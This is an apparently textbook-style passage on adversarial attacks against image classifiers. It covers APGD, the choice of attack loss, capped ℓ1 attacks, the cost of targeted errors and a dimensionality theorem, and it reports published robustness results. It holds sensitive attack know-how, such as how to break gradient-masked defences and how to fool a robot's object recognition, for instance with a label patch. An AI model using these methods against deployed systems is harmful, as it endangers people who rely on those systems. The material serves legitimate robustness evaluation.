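Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε, twice the budget, and shortens it when progress is poor. The tester chooses only the loss and the number of iterations. The procedure is:

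1. Take a PGD step, then combine 75% of that step with 25% of the previous movement and project again. This momentum keeps the early, very long steps from changing direction too abruptly.
2. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
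4. After halving, return to the best point found so far.

With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search can explore during the long first interval and settle during the shorter later ones. If the step size halves at every checkpoint up to 93, the final steps have length ε/64.

In the bouncing search, only every other step raises the loss, so APGD would halve the step size to 0.175 and return to the better point, 0.35. If we ignore momentum, the next step lands at 0.175, where the margin is about −0.009 and the classifier's label is wrong.

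Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They compared it with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

Most of the exceptions were networks on which PGD worked best with a very large step size of 2ε. Steps this large move the search around the permitted region almost at random, which can work better than taking small steps up the gradient when the gradients are misleading.

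### Choosing the loss

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step rule. The table gives average robust accuracy over the networks, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which uses momentum and a step of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

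Changing the loss in PGD from cross-entropy to the margin lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Keeping cross-entropy but replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 points. On networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, the losses gave similar results.

For true class y, logits z and probabilities p, an indiscriminate attack can maximise any of these:

- Cross-entropy: −log p_y
- Margin loss: the highest wrong logit minus z_y, which is −M(y, x)
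- DLR: the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits

The gradient of cross-entropy can be written as

Σ p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i.

Each wrong class contributes to the input gradient in proportion to its probability. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, the wrong classes' probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient, as happened with defensive distillation.

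Multiplying every logit in the three-class example by the same number makes the network more confident without moving any boundary. At the origin, the gradients then change as follows:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy gradient | Margin-loss gradient | DLR gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | (−0.25, −0.75) | (1, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
| 10 | 99.3% | (0.066, −0.002) | (10, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
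| 100 | almost 100% | (2 × 10⁻²⁰, almost 0) | (100, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
| 300 | 100% after rounding | (0, 0) in 32-bit arithmetic | (300, 0) | (2.5, 2) |

At a scale of 10, the cross-entropy gradient points towards the runner-up, class 3, which is 0.5 away. It previously pointed mainly towards class 2, which is only 0.2 away. At a scale of 300 the gradient is zero, so PGD starting from the origin cannot move.

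Scaling up the logits lengthens the margin-loss gradient but doesn't change its direction. PGD discards the gradient's length, so ordinary rescaling doesn't affect it, although Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. The DLR loss doesn't change, because rescaling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same number.

DLR can still lead the search in the wrong direction. In the example, its gradient points away from class 2. Moving along the gradient increases both coordinates, which lowers f2 and widens the gap in the denominator. A DLR search from the origin with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 therefore misses the reachable error, as a margin search does.

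DLR also needs at least three classes, and a targeted version needs a different denominator. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the true class had the highest logit and the target had the third-highest, because the numerator and denominator would be the same difference between logits. Croce and Hein replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. They use this version in AutoAttack, running APGD against several target classes in turn.

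Cross-entropy can fail badly as an attack loss on real networks. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy but 44.5% under APGD with DLR. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradients was zero. Masked gradients of this kind show that the attack has failed and are not evidence of robustness. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. Another defence had 89.5% robust accuracy under cross-entropy but 0.5% under DLR. The DLR attacks used five random starts and the cross-entropy attacks used one, but restarts alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

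Yet cross-entropy is sometimes the best choice. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it left 44.8% robust accuracy after one run, while untargeted DLR left 46.0% after five. DLR is a safer choice than the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

Antoniou and colleagues alternate between losses within a single PGD run. With 100 iterations and no restarts, this beat the single-loss versions on all 25 networks they tested. They suggest that switching losses makes the search visit more distant points. The method is worth considering when there is only enough computation for one run.

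### A high loss is not always a confident error

Maximising the cross-entropy of the true label lowers the network's confidence in that label. It puts no condition on where the lost probability goes. Four possible outputs of a three-class network show the difference:

| True class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy of true class | Margin of true class | Margin of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
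| 34% | 33% | 33% | 1.08 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 2.30 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 2.30 | −2.20 | 2.20 |

The first output has a higher cross-entropy than the second, but only the second is misclassified. A search that returns only the point with the highest loss could discard a successful attack, so a tester should check the label after every step. The last two outputs have the same cross-entropy, although the network's confidence in A is twice as high in the last one.

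The margin of the true class distinguishes right labels from wrong ones, but it compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class. In the third output, A and B tie, so the classifier does not predict either wrong label confidently. An attacker who needs a confident error towards one particular label should maximise that label's margin.

Minimising the cross-entropy of a target is another option, and its gradient fades at a different point in the attack. The downhill direction is

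Σ p_i (∇z_t − ∇z_i), summed over every class i except t.

When the network is sure of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the pull towards the target has almost full strength. In the three-class example with logits multiplied by 300, a targeted search for class 2 starts with the direction (−900, −1200), although the indiscriminate gradient is zero. (The software must compute the loss directly from the logits, because a target probability that has rounded to zero has no finite logarithm.)

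The cross-entropy gradient shrinks only as the model becomes confident in the target class. At a target probability of 99%, the weights p_i on the other classes add up to 0.01. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy cannot push a confidently misclassified input any further. This conclusion is slightly too strong for PGD, which needs only the gradient's direction and can continue until the gradient rounds to zero. The target's logit margin has no such limit, so it is a better objective for an attacker who wants the most confident error possible.

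Confident errors matter most when the classifier changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein attacked defences that add randomness to the network, averaging 20 gradients per step for most of them. In all nine tests, APGD with cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy more than APGD with DLR. They think it is useful here because it keeps lowering confidence in the true class. On one of these networks, robust accuracy was 11.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and 63.1% under the minimum-perturbation attack FAB. FAB returns points on or very close to the decision boundary, where a small random change in the network can restore the correct label.

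### The iCub experiment

Melis and colleagues used maximum-confidence attacks to test the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects that a person shows it. Retraining a deep network on the robot would take too much computing power, so a fixed network trained on ImageNet turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, called deep features, and the robot retrains only a small classifier that identifies objects from these features.

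The full dataset had about 20,000 pictures of 28 objects, four from each of seven kinds, such as cups, plates and detergents. A smaller version kept one object of each kind. Melis and colleagues attacked 100 examples per object and measured accuracy at a series of ℓ2 budgets. They ran indiscriminate and targeted attacks, and averaged the targeted results over different target objects.

They compared three classifiers, all support vector machines (SVMs), which give each object a score:

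- SVM, a linear version.
- SVM-RBF, a nonlinear version whose scores fall as an input moves away from the training data.
- SVM-adv, which is SVM-RBF with a rejection rule. If no object has a positive score, the robot refuses to classify the picture and can ask a person for the label.

SVM and SVM-RBF lost accuracy at similar rates as the budget grew. SVM-adv lost it more slowly in most cases, and its measured performance improved at very small budgets. Melis and colleagues suggest that even slight changes moved the pictures into empty regions of feature space, where the rule rejected them. A stricter threshold protected the robot further but made it reject more unaltered pictures.

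The rule failed at larger budgets because the attack moved the features out of the empty region and into one occupied by another object's training examples. The picture still looked like the original object. Biggio and Roli report that the changes only became barely visible at an ℓ2 length of about 150 to 200. A length of 200, spread evenly over a picture's 49,152 colour values, changes each value by less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

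Melis and colleagues traced the problem to the fixed deep network. They perturbed images by an ℓ2 distance of 10, either at random or adversarially, and measured how far the deep features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average and adversarial ones by 2.386, over 100 times as far. Changing only the final classifier does not fix this instability, so they recommend retraining the deep network to make its features more stable.

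The results for small budgets probably overstate how well the rejection rule works, because the attack's objective did not include it. A target score of −0.2 and a next-best score of −0.9 give a large margin of 0.7, but the robot rejects the picture because both scores are negative. An attack that also required a positive target score might have succeeded with a smaller change to the picture.

In another test, Melis and colleagues let the attack change only the label on a bottle of laundry detergent, and the system classified the bottle as a cup. The search was restricted to the label from the start, so the attack could concentrate its changes there. An attacker could in principle print such a pattern as a sticker, though Melis and colleagues did not make one.

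### Adding a limit per coordinate to an ℓ1 attack

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image but allows large changes to a few pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured how much these attacks depend on such concentrated changes by keeping the ℓ1 budget and capping the change to each colour value.

They modified three attacks: APGD, FMN and SLIDE, a relative of PGD that changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step. They ran each for 100 steps on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network, giving 18 settings. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

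That cap was at most 32/255 in all 18 settings and at most 8/255 in 11 of them. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. The small size of the caps is more informative than this figure, because the selection rule guaranteed at least 95%. The median peak change fell by 80%, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled.

On an ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with each value's change capped at 4/255. Under that cap, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use its whole budget of 20, instead of fully flipping just 20 values. The cap also reduced two automated measures of visual difference by more than 60%, although this doesn't establish that people would find the changes harder to see.

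Networks trained to resist attacks gave less consistent results, and no single cap suits every network. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. This makes sense, since a cap on each value forces an ℓ1 attack towards the small, widespread changes these networks were trained to resist.

The method of enforcing the cap mattered far more than the cap itself. Shirian and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10 at a cap of 16/255. One projected the perturbation onto all the constraints after every step, while the other ran the attack to completion without a cap and then clipped the largest changes.

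| Attack | Success when clipped afterwards | Success when capped during the search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

The gap for FMN is 88 percentage points. FMN searches for the smallest perturbation and usually ends just across the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of the perturbation is likely to restore the correct label. APGD's errors were more confident and more often remained after clipping.

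The three-class example shows that clipping can make an attack fail when another attack within the same limits would succeed. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 and class 2 as the target, the best uncapped attack uses the whole budget on x2, which has the larger weight, and reaches (0, −0.3) with a margin of 0.2. Clipping each change to 0.15 leaves half the budget unused and gives (0, −0.15), where the margin is −0.4 and the attack fails. A search that includes the cap as a constraint uses the other half on x1 and reaches (−0.15, −0.15), where the margin is 0.05 and the attack succeeds.

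A tester should build every real restriction into the search, such as a cap on perturbation size, a sticker's outline, a rule that keywords can only be added, or a detector that rejects odd inputs. Clipping an unrestricted solution afterwards tests only that one solution, so its failure is weak evidence that no valid attack exists.

Extra restrictions can help a weak search. On one ImageNet network, APGD's success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation also satisfies the original ℓ1 budget, so a perfect uncapped search would have done at least as well, and the actual uncapped search must have missed some errors. When success rises under a tighter limit, the successes found there also count under the looser limit, and the uncapped attack needs more restarts or a different solver.

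## How much more a targeted error costs

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label never needs a smaller perturbation than one who accepts any error, because the indiscriminate distance is the smallest of the targeted distances. The difference depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner measured three cases. For the average case, they picked the target at random from the wrong labels. For the best and worst cases, they ran the attack toward every wrong label and kept the one that needed the smallest or largest change, respectively.

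The best case amounts to an indiscriminate attack carried out one target at a time. Carlini and Wagner describe an ordinary indiscriminate attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to get the same result.

On ImageNet, 100 target labels were sampled at random because attacking all 999 wrong labels would have taken too much computation. Random sampling doesn't bias the average distance, but a sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including the nearest wrong label, and the same chance of including the farthest. The best-case distance is therefore probably too large and the worst-case distance too small.

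Their attacks reached every target they tried, at these mean distances:

| Norm and dataset | Best target | Random target | Worst target | Random ÷ best | Worst ÷ best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
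| ℓ∞, ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ℓ0, MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| ℓ0, ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |

The CIFAR-10 ratios may be slightly too high. The network already mislabelled 20% of the images, and Carlini and Wagner note that the best case requires no change to these images. If their mean of 0.17 includes those zeros, the mean for correctly classified images is about 0.21, and the ratio for a random target drops from 1.9 to about 1.6.

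Targeted attacks need the largest relative increase in perturbation size in ℓ0. Pintor and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they ran FMN on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The median targeted distance was 1.7 times the indiscriminate one in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, 2.3 times in ℓ1 and 2.4 times in ℓ0. This is probably because an attack restricted to a few pixels changes the most effective ones first. Once those reach black or white, the attack has to change less effective pixels to raise the target's logit further.

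### How much of the gap comes from the solver

These ratios compare distances found by solvers, and Scionis and colleagues point out that such distances are only upper bounds on the true minima. A ratio of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. It will be too high if the solver overestimates the distance by a larger factor for difficult targets than for easy ones.

Rony and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with DDN, again using 100 random targets. Their mean ℓ2 distances show how the gap changes with the length of the search:

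| DDN steps | Any wrong label | Average target | Worst target | Average ÷ any | Worst ÷ any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.383 | 1.026 | 1.707 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 0.375 | 0.902 | 1.363 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.362 | 0.844 | 1.224 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

Running DDN for ten times as many steps shortened the indiscriminate perturbations by 6% and the worst-target ones by 28%, and the worst-target distance was still falling at 1,000 steps. DDN's worst-target ratio of 3.4 is about half of Carlini and Wagner's 6.9. That comparison is rough because the two groups used different random images, but the trend within DDN's results suggests that part of the original gap came from unfinished searches.

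In Carlini and Wagner's results, the ℓ2 ratio for a random target rises from 1.9 on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image, to 3.0 on ImageNet, with 268,203. Targeting may get harder as images get larger, but ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, and the more wrong labels there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be compared with the average. Separating the two effects requires testing the same pictures with the same labels at several sizes.

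### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran this experiment. They took three sets of large pictures and shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 colour values per picture:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
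- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the classifier must identify which of ten image generators made each one.

They used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. They trained each design without a defence, with adversarial training, and with two kinds of preprocessing meant to remove perturbations (JPEG compression and denoising). Training a separate network for each resolution brought the total to 192. For the targeted tests, they used only the network that best resisted indiscriminate attacks on each dataset at each resolution.

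The attack was PGD with a budget too large to have any effect. It took small steps, up to 5,000 of them, and stopped as soon as it got the wanted error. The researchers measured each perturbation by its mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared ℓ2 length divided by the number of colour values. They then reported the MSE at which 90% of the attacks had succeeded. The table gives these figures in millionths:

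| Dataset and resolution | Any wrong label | Average over targets | Worst target | Average ÷ any | Worst ÷ any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | 667 | 2,550 | 4,170 | 3.82 | 6.25 |
| VegSeed, 128 | 100 | 332 | 450 | 3.32 | 4.50 |
| VegSeed, 256 | 73.6 | 160 | 219 | 2.17 | 2.97 |
| VegSeed, 400 | 43.2 | 97.1 | 136 | 2.25 | 3.15 |
| Food-30, 64 | 315 | 1,120 | 1,720 | 3.56 | 5.46 |
| Food-30, 128 | 149 | 472 | 746 | 3.17 | 5.00 |
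| Food-30, 256 | 86.5 | 253 | 359 | 2.92 | 4.15 |
| Food-30, 400 | 56.6 | 149 | 250 | 2.63 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | 71.1 | 246 | 459 | 3.46 | 6.46 |
| ResynthDB, 128 | 37.5 | 85.1 | 128 | 2.27 | 3.41 |
| ResynthDB, 256 | 6.48 | 16.3 | 24.1 | 2.52 | 3.71 |
| ResynthDB, 400 | 3.28 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 3.90 | 6.48 |

Between 64 and 400 pixels, the average ratio fell on VegSeed and Food-30 but rose on ResynthDB. The worst-target ratio fell from 6.25 to 3.15 on VegSeed and from 5.46 to 4.41 on Food-30, but ended almost where it began on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to numerical fluctuations, because the ResynthDB perturbations at 400 pixels are extremely small.

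MSE makes the gap look larger than it is in ℓ2, because it squares the length. To convert a ratio, take its square root:

| Average over targets, ℓ2 ratio | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Food-30 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |

An average target needed a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as large in ℓ2 norm as an indiscriminate error did, and the hardest target needed one 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The researchers also examined every pair of source and target classes and found none for which a targeted attack was infeasible in practice.

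Food-30 gives the clearest evidence about resolution because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four sizes. On VegSeed, the tested network changed from EfficientNet at 64 pixels to ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. On ResynthDB, it changed from MobileNet to EfficientNet at 256 pixels and to CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. The ResynthDB ratio also rose at 400 pixels, so the rise may come from the change of network and have nothing to do with resolution.

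The attack could also have distorted the ratios. The researchers tuned its step size for the indiscriminate runs but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted ones, which may have made targeted errors appear to need larger perturbations than they do. The attack also stopped at its first success, whereas DDN or FMN would have continued searching for a closer adversarial example.

Whether adversarial examples get easier to make as resolution rises depends on the measure. On Food-30, the indiscriminate MSE fell by a factor of more than five, but the number of colour values rose by a factor of 39. The ℓ2 length therefore grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, even though the change to each pixel became fainter. The extra length needed for an average target also grew, from about 1.7 to 3.2. At a given resolution, the ratio of targeted to indiscriminate ℓ2 length is simply the square root of the corresponding MSE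 ratio.

### A theorem about large images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the relative increase in perturbation size needed to reach a target label tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The proof represents each possible picture with n colour values as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and compares the volumes of the regions that the classifier assigns to each label.

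It relies on concentration of measure. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points more than ε away from it fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube, in any number of dimensions. That is about 4% for ε = 1 and less than four millionths for ε = 2. These distances are tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 693 for a 400-by-400-pixel colour picture.

For indiscriminate attacks, the argument is short, and Shafahi and colleagues had already made it. If the true label's region fills less than half of the cube, the wrong labels fill more than half, so almost every point is close to an error. A single target's region may be much smaller than half, so the new proof first enlarges it:

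1. Assume that every label's region fills at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, in any number of dimensions.
2. Choose a distance ε₀ for which e^(−πε₀²) is less than V₀. The points within ε₀ of the target's region must then fill at least half of the cube. If they didn't, the other points would fill more than half. The target's region is more than ε₀ from all of those points, so it could fill at most e^(−πε₀²), which contradicts step 1.
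3. Apply the concentration property to the enlarged region. All but a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within ε + ε₀ of the target.
4. Move from volumes to pictures. If the probability density of the true class never exceeds U, at most a fraction U·e^(−πε²) of its pictures lie farther away than that.

An indiscriminate attack needs a distance of about ε by this argument, and a targeted attack needs ε + ε₀. The extra distance ε₀ is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), which is only 1.04 if 30 labels share the cube equally. It doesn't grow with n. If the MSE stays fixed at γ, however, ε = √(nγ) does grow, so the ratio of the two MSEs,

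(1 + ε₀/ε)²,

approaches 1.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Step 4 assumes that the density limit U does not grow with the number of dimensions n, but the researchers' own measurements contradict this. For each class, they found the smallest box that was aligned with the data's main directions of variation and held all the class's pictures, and they expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For the average Food-30 class, λ rose from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96 pixels, and it rose similarly in the other two datasets. A class contained in such a box must have a peak density of at least e^(λn), which grows exponentially with n.

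With that density, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the MSE exceeds λ/π. Even for λ = 0.80, the lowest of the average values, that threshold is about 0.25. An attacker allowed that much MSE could replace any picture with plain grey. In the experiments, perturbations for average targets had MSEs of 0.003 or less, and most were far smaller.

The estimates of λ are rough. To measure a volume in so many dimensions, the researchers needed at least 30,000 pictures per class, and they made most of them by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller than estimated to make the guarantee meaningful at an MSE of 0.0001. The researchers acknowledge that the corresponding guarantee for indiscriminate attacks becomes meaningless, and that the theorem's assumptions are questionable for real data.

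The assumption in step 1 is also doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each label a substantial share of the cube. But if real pictures occupy an exponentially small part of the cube, accuracy on those pictures is weak evidence of how the classifier labels the rest.

Tests with random noise suggest that the shares can be very unequal. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, gave 1,000 noise images to each of four ImageNet networks. One network labelled 98.9% of them "doormat", and ResNet-50 labelled 78.8% "window screen". In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), a larger network classified a million noise patterns using just over half of its 1,000 labels. These tests are only indirect evidence about volume, because neither sampled the cube uniformly and the second used much smaller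 images than the network was trained on.

The theorem's conclusion can still hold when regions are small, since a region that fills one millionth of the cube gives an ε₀ of only 2.1. It fails if a region's share of the cube shrinks exponentially with n, because ε₀ then grows as fast as ε and the ratio no longer approaches 1.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would compare distances that are sufficient for nearly all pictures, while an attacker cares about the smallest distance that works for one picture. In the three-class example, an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to reach either wrong class, so the sufficient distances have a ratio of 1, but the smallest distances are 0.2 and 0.5, a ratio of 2.5.

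The Food-30 results agree with the theorem's conclusion but not with its explanation, which implies that the extra ℓ2 distance a targeted attack needs should stay roughly constant as the indiscriminate distance grows. The measured extra distance nearly doubled, and the ratio fell only because the indiscriminate distance grew faster. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

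### Why some targets are farther away

Labels with low original scores tend to be harder targets. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found that this also holds for attackers without gradients. A low score doesn't guarantee that a target is difficult, however, because the distance also depends on how fast the gap in logits closes as the perturbation grows.

A targeted attack also has to do more than an indiscriminate one, which can succeed just by weakening the evidence for the true class until another label overtakes it. A targeted attacker usually has to add evidence for the chosen label and keep every other label below it.

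Menn and colleagues found visible signs of both processes. To cancel out the quirks of individual networks, they averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for the same picture, using ten noisy copies of it per network. The indiscriminate perturbations looked like negatives of the original object. When they were inverted, twelve people picked the right class from 20 options about 81% of the time. A targeted perturbation that turned a Siamese cat into a "tiger" added orange fur and stripes.

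Similar results were hard to get for a very different target, such as a car. Menn and colleagues suggest there are many ways to make a cat resemble a car, so different networks add different features, and averaging may cancel them. They didn't measure how distance varies with the target, so this supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's hardest case was probably turning a 7 into a 6. It was one of the few ℓ2 attacks that visibly changed the image. The two digits share few strokes, so the attacker can reuse little of the original.

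### Which labels appear when the attacker demands none

An indiscriminate attack on a single image tends to produce a label that resembles the true one. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), such an attack on MNIST turned 53.5% of the misclassified 4s into 9s and 39.3% of the misclassified 0s into 6s. It turned 0.0% of the misclassified 7s into 6s, the pair that Carlini and Wagner found hardest. Yet their targeted attack always succeeded, even on that pair. If a label never appears in an indiscriminate test, other errors were easier to cause, but an attacker may still be able to reach that label.

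*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71% received a label that had been among the top five predictions for the original picture. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 85% received the label of another animal in that group, which covers 130 of the 1,000 classes. For birds, which cover 59 classes, the figure was 71%. The researchers ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. A tester who counts every wrong label equally could report a high success rate even if most of the errors were harmless.

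The pattern changes when one perturbation rule has to work for every picture. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, trained a small image filter to cause errors. At each pixel, it adds a weighted sum of the surrounding 5 × 5 block, using the same weights across the whole picture and for every picture. They trained filters of two strengths on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested them on 5,000 others. These were the most common wrong labels from ResNet-50 that they name:

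| Typical change of 8 levels out of 255 | Share of errors | Typical change of 25 levels out of 255 | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window screen | 39.1% | Swing | 20.1% |
| Spider web | 1.0% | Mountain bike | 10.4% |
| Harp | 0.8% | Dung beetle | 3.0% |
| Shopping basket | 0.7% | Pinwheel | 2.8% |

If the errors had been spread evenly over the classes, each label would have received about 0.1% of them. The top five labels for the two strengths did not overlap, so where the errors concentrate depends on the filter as well as the network.

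ResNet-50 also gave the label "window screen" to most of Menn and colleagues' noise images. The weaker filter may therefore add a fine texture that pushes pictures towards the label the network usually gives to noise. That can't be the whole explanation, since "swing" was not among the labels for noise.

Universal perturbations, which add the same δ to every picture, show a similar concentration of wrong labels. In *FG-UAP* (2022), the most common wrong label on every network tested was the label the network gave to the perturbation alone. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeats an earlier hypothesis that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. If so, they would be easy targets from almost any starting picture, and labels that noise never produces would tend to be harder.

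## Trying one target class at a time to find any error

Causing a specific error is never easier than causing just any error, but targeted searches often find errors that an indiscriminate search misses. In the three-class example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, a search that raises the highest wrong logit moves toward class 3 and fails, while a search that targets class 2 succeeds.

The indiscriminate problem accepts more solutions, but the local gradient determines which class the search moves toward at each step. Naming a target fixes that class in advance. If the tester repeats the search for every wrong class, at least one run will aim at a reachable class, if one exists.

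### One run per wrong class

Gowal and colleagues used this idea in their MultiTargeted attack, which runs PGD with restarts. Each restart takes a new target t and maximises the target's logit minus the true class's logit. Once that difference is positive, the true class no longer has the highest logit, so the network has made an error, even if a third class has a higher logit than both. The attack counts any such error as a success. Each run is therefore easier than a real targeted attack, which must also keep t's logit above every other class's.

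On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, MultiTargeted found more errors than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. On three of them, it found clearly more even when it targeted only the two highest-scoring wrong classes. Extra restarts barely helped ordinary PGD, and a single run per target did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Two versions of an ImageNet network, one with added denoising layers, differed in robustness under PGD but were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

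With very long searches (180,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST), these accuracies remained:

| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MNIST is the exception. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients varied around test images and found that this MNIST network was far from linear near those images, while the CIFAR-10 networks were nearly linear. One run per target is almost enough on a nearly linear network, but on a strongly curved one a run towards the right target can still get stuck, so extra starting points help more than extra targets. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, which fits this explanation.

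Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, fault the usual margin loss for using the "highest wrong logit", which considers only one competitor at each step. In 20-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, the margin loss succeeded on 49.1% of images, while separate searches for each target class succeeded on 51.4%. The gains on three other datasets were between 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points. Separate searches involve more runs, so part of these gains may come from extra computation. Gowal and colleagues rule out this explanation in their own comparison by giving the methods equal computation.

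### Which classes an indiscriminate search reaches

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks with indiscriminate APGD and recorded the wrong labels, which mostly fell in only a few classes. Averaged over the networks, about 60% of the misclassified cars were labelled as trucks and 0.4% as horses. About 45% of the misclassified planes were labelled as ships, and cats and dogs were mostly mistaken for each other.

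The labels were concentrated in a few classes, although every pair of classes appeared at least occasionally in the averages. This concentration doesn't prove that the search was at fault. Even a perfect indiscriminate solver looking for the smallest change would produce lopsided labels if "truck" is the nearest wrong class for most cars.

Better evidence comes from making the search more varied. Schwinn and colleagues' attack, Jitter, rescales the network's outputs, replaces the loss with a distance between those outputs and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the outputs at every step. It beat the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on all 19 networks, usually by less than 1.5 points over the best of the three. On one network, the noise alone cut robust accuracy from 18.1% to 7.5%. On another, Jitter reached visibly more wrong classes than DLR and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points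 more. The indiscriminate searches had been missing reachable errors, at least on those two networks.

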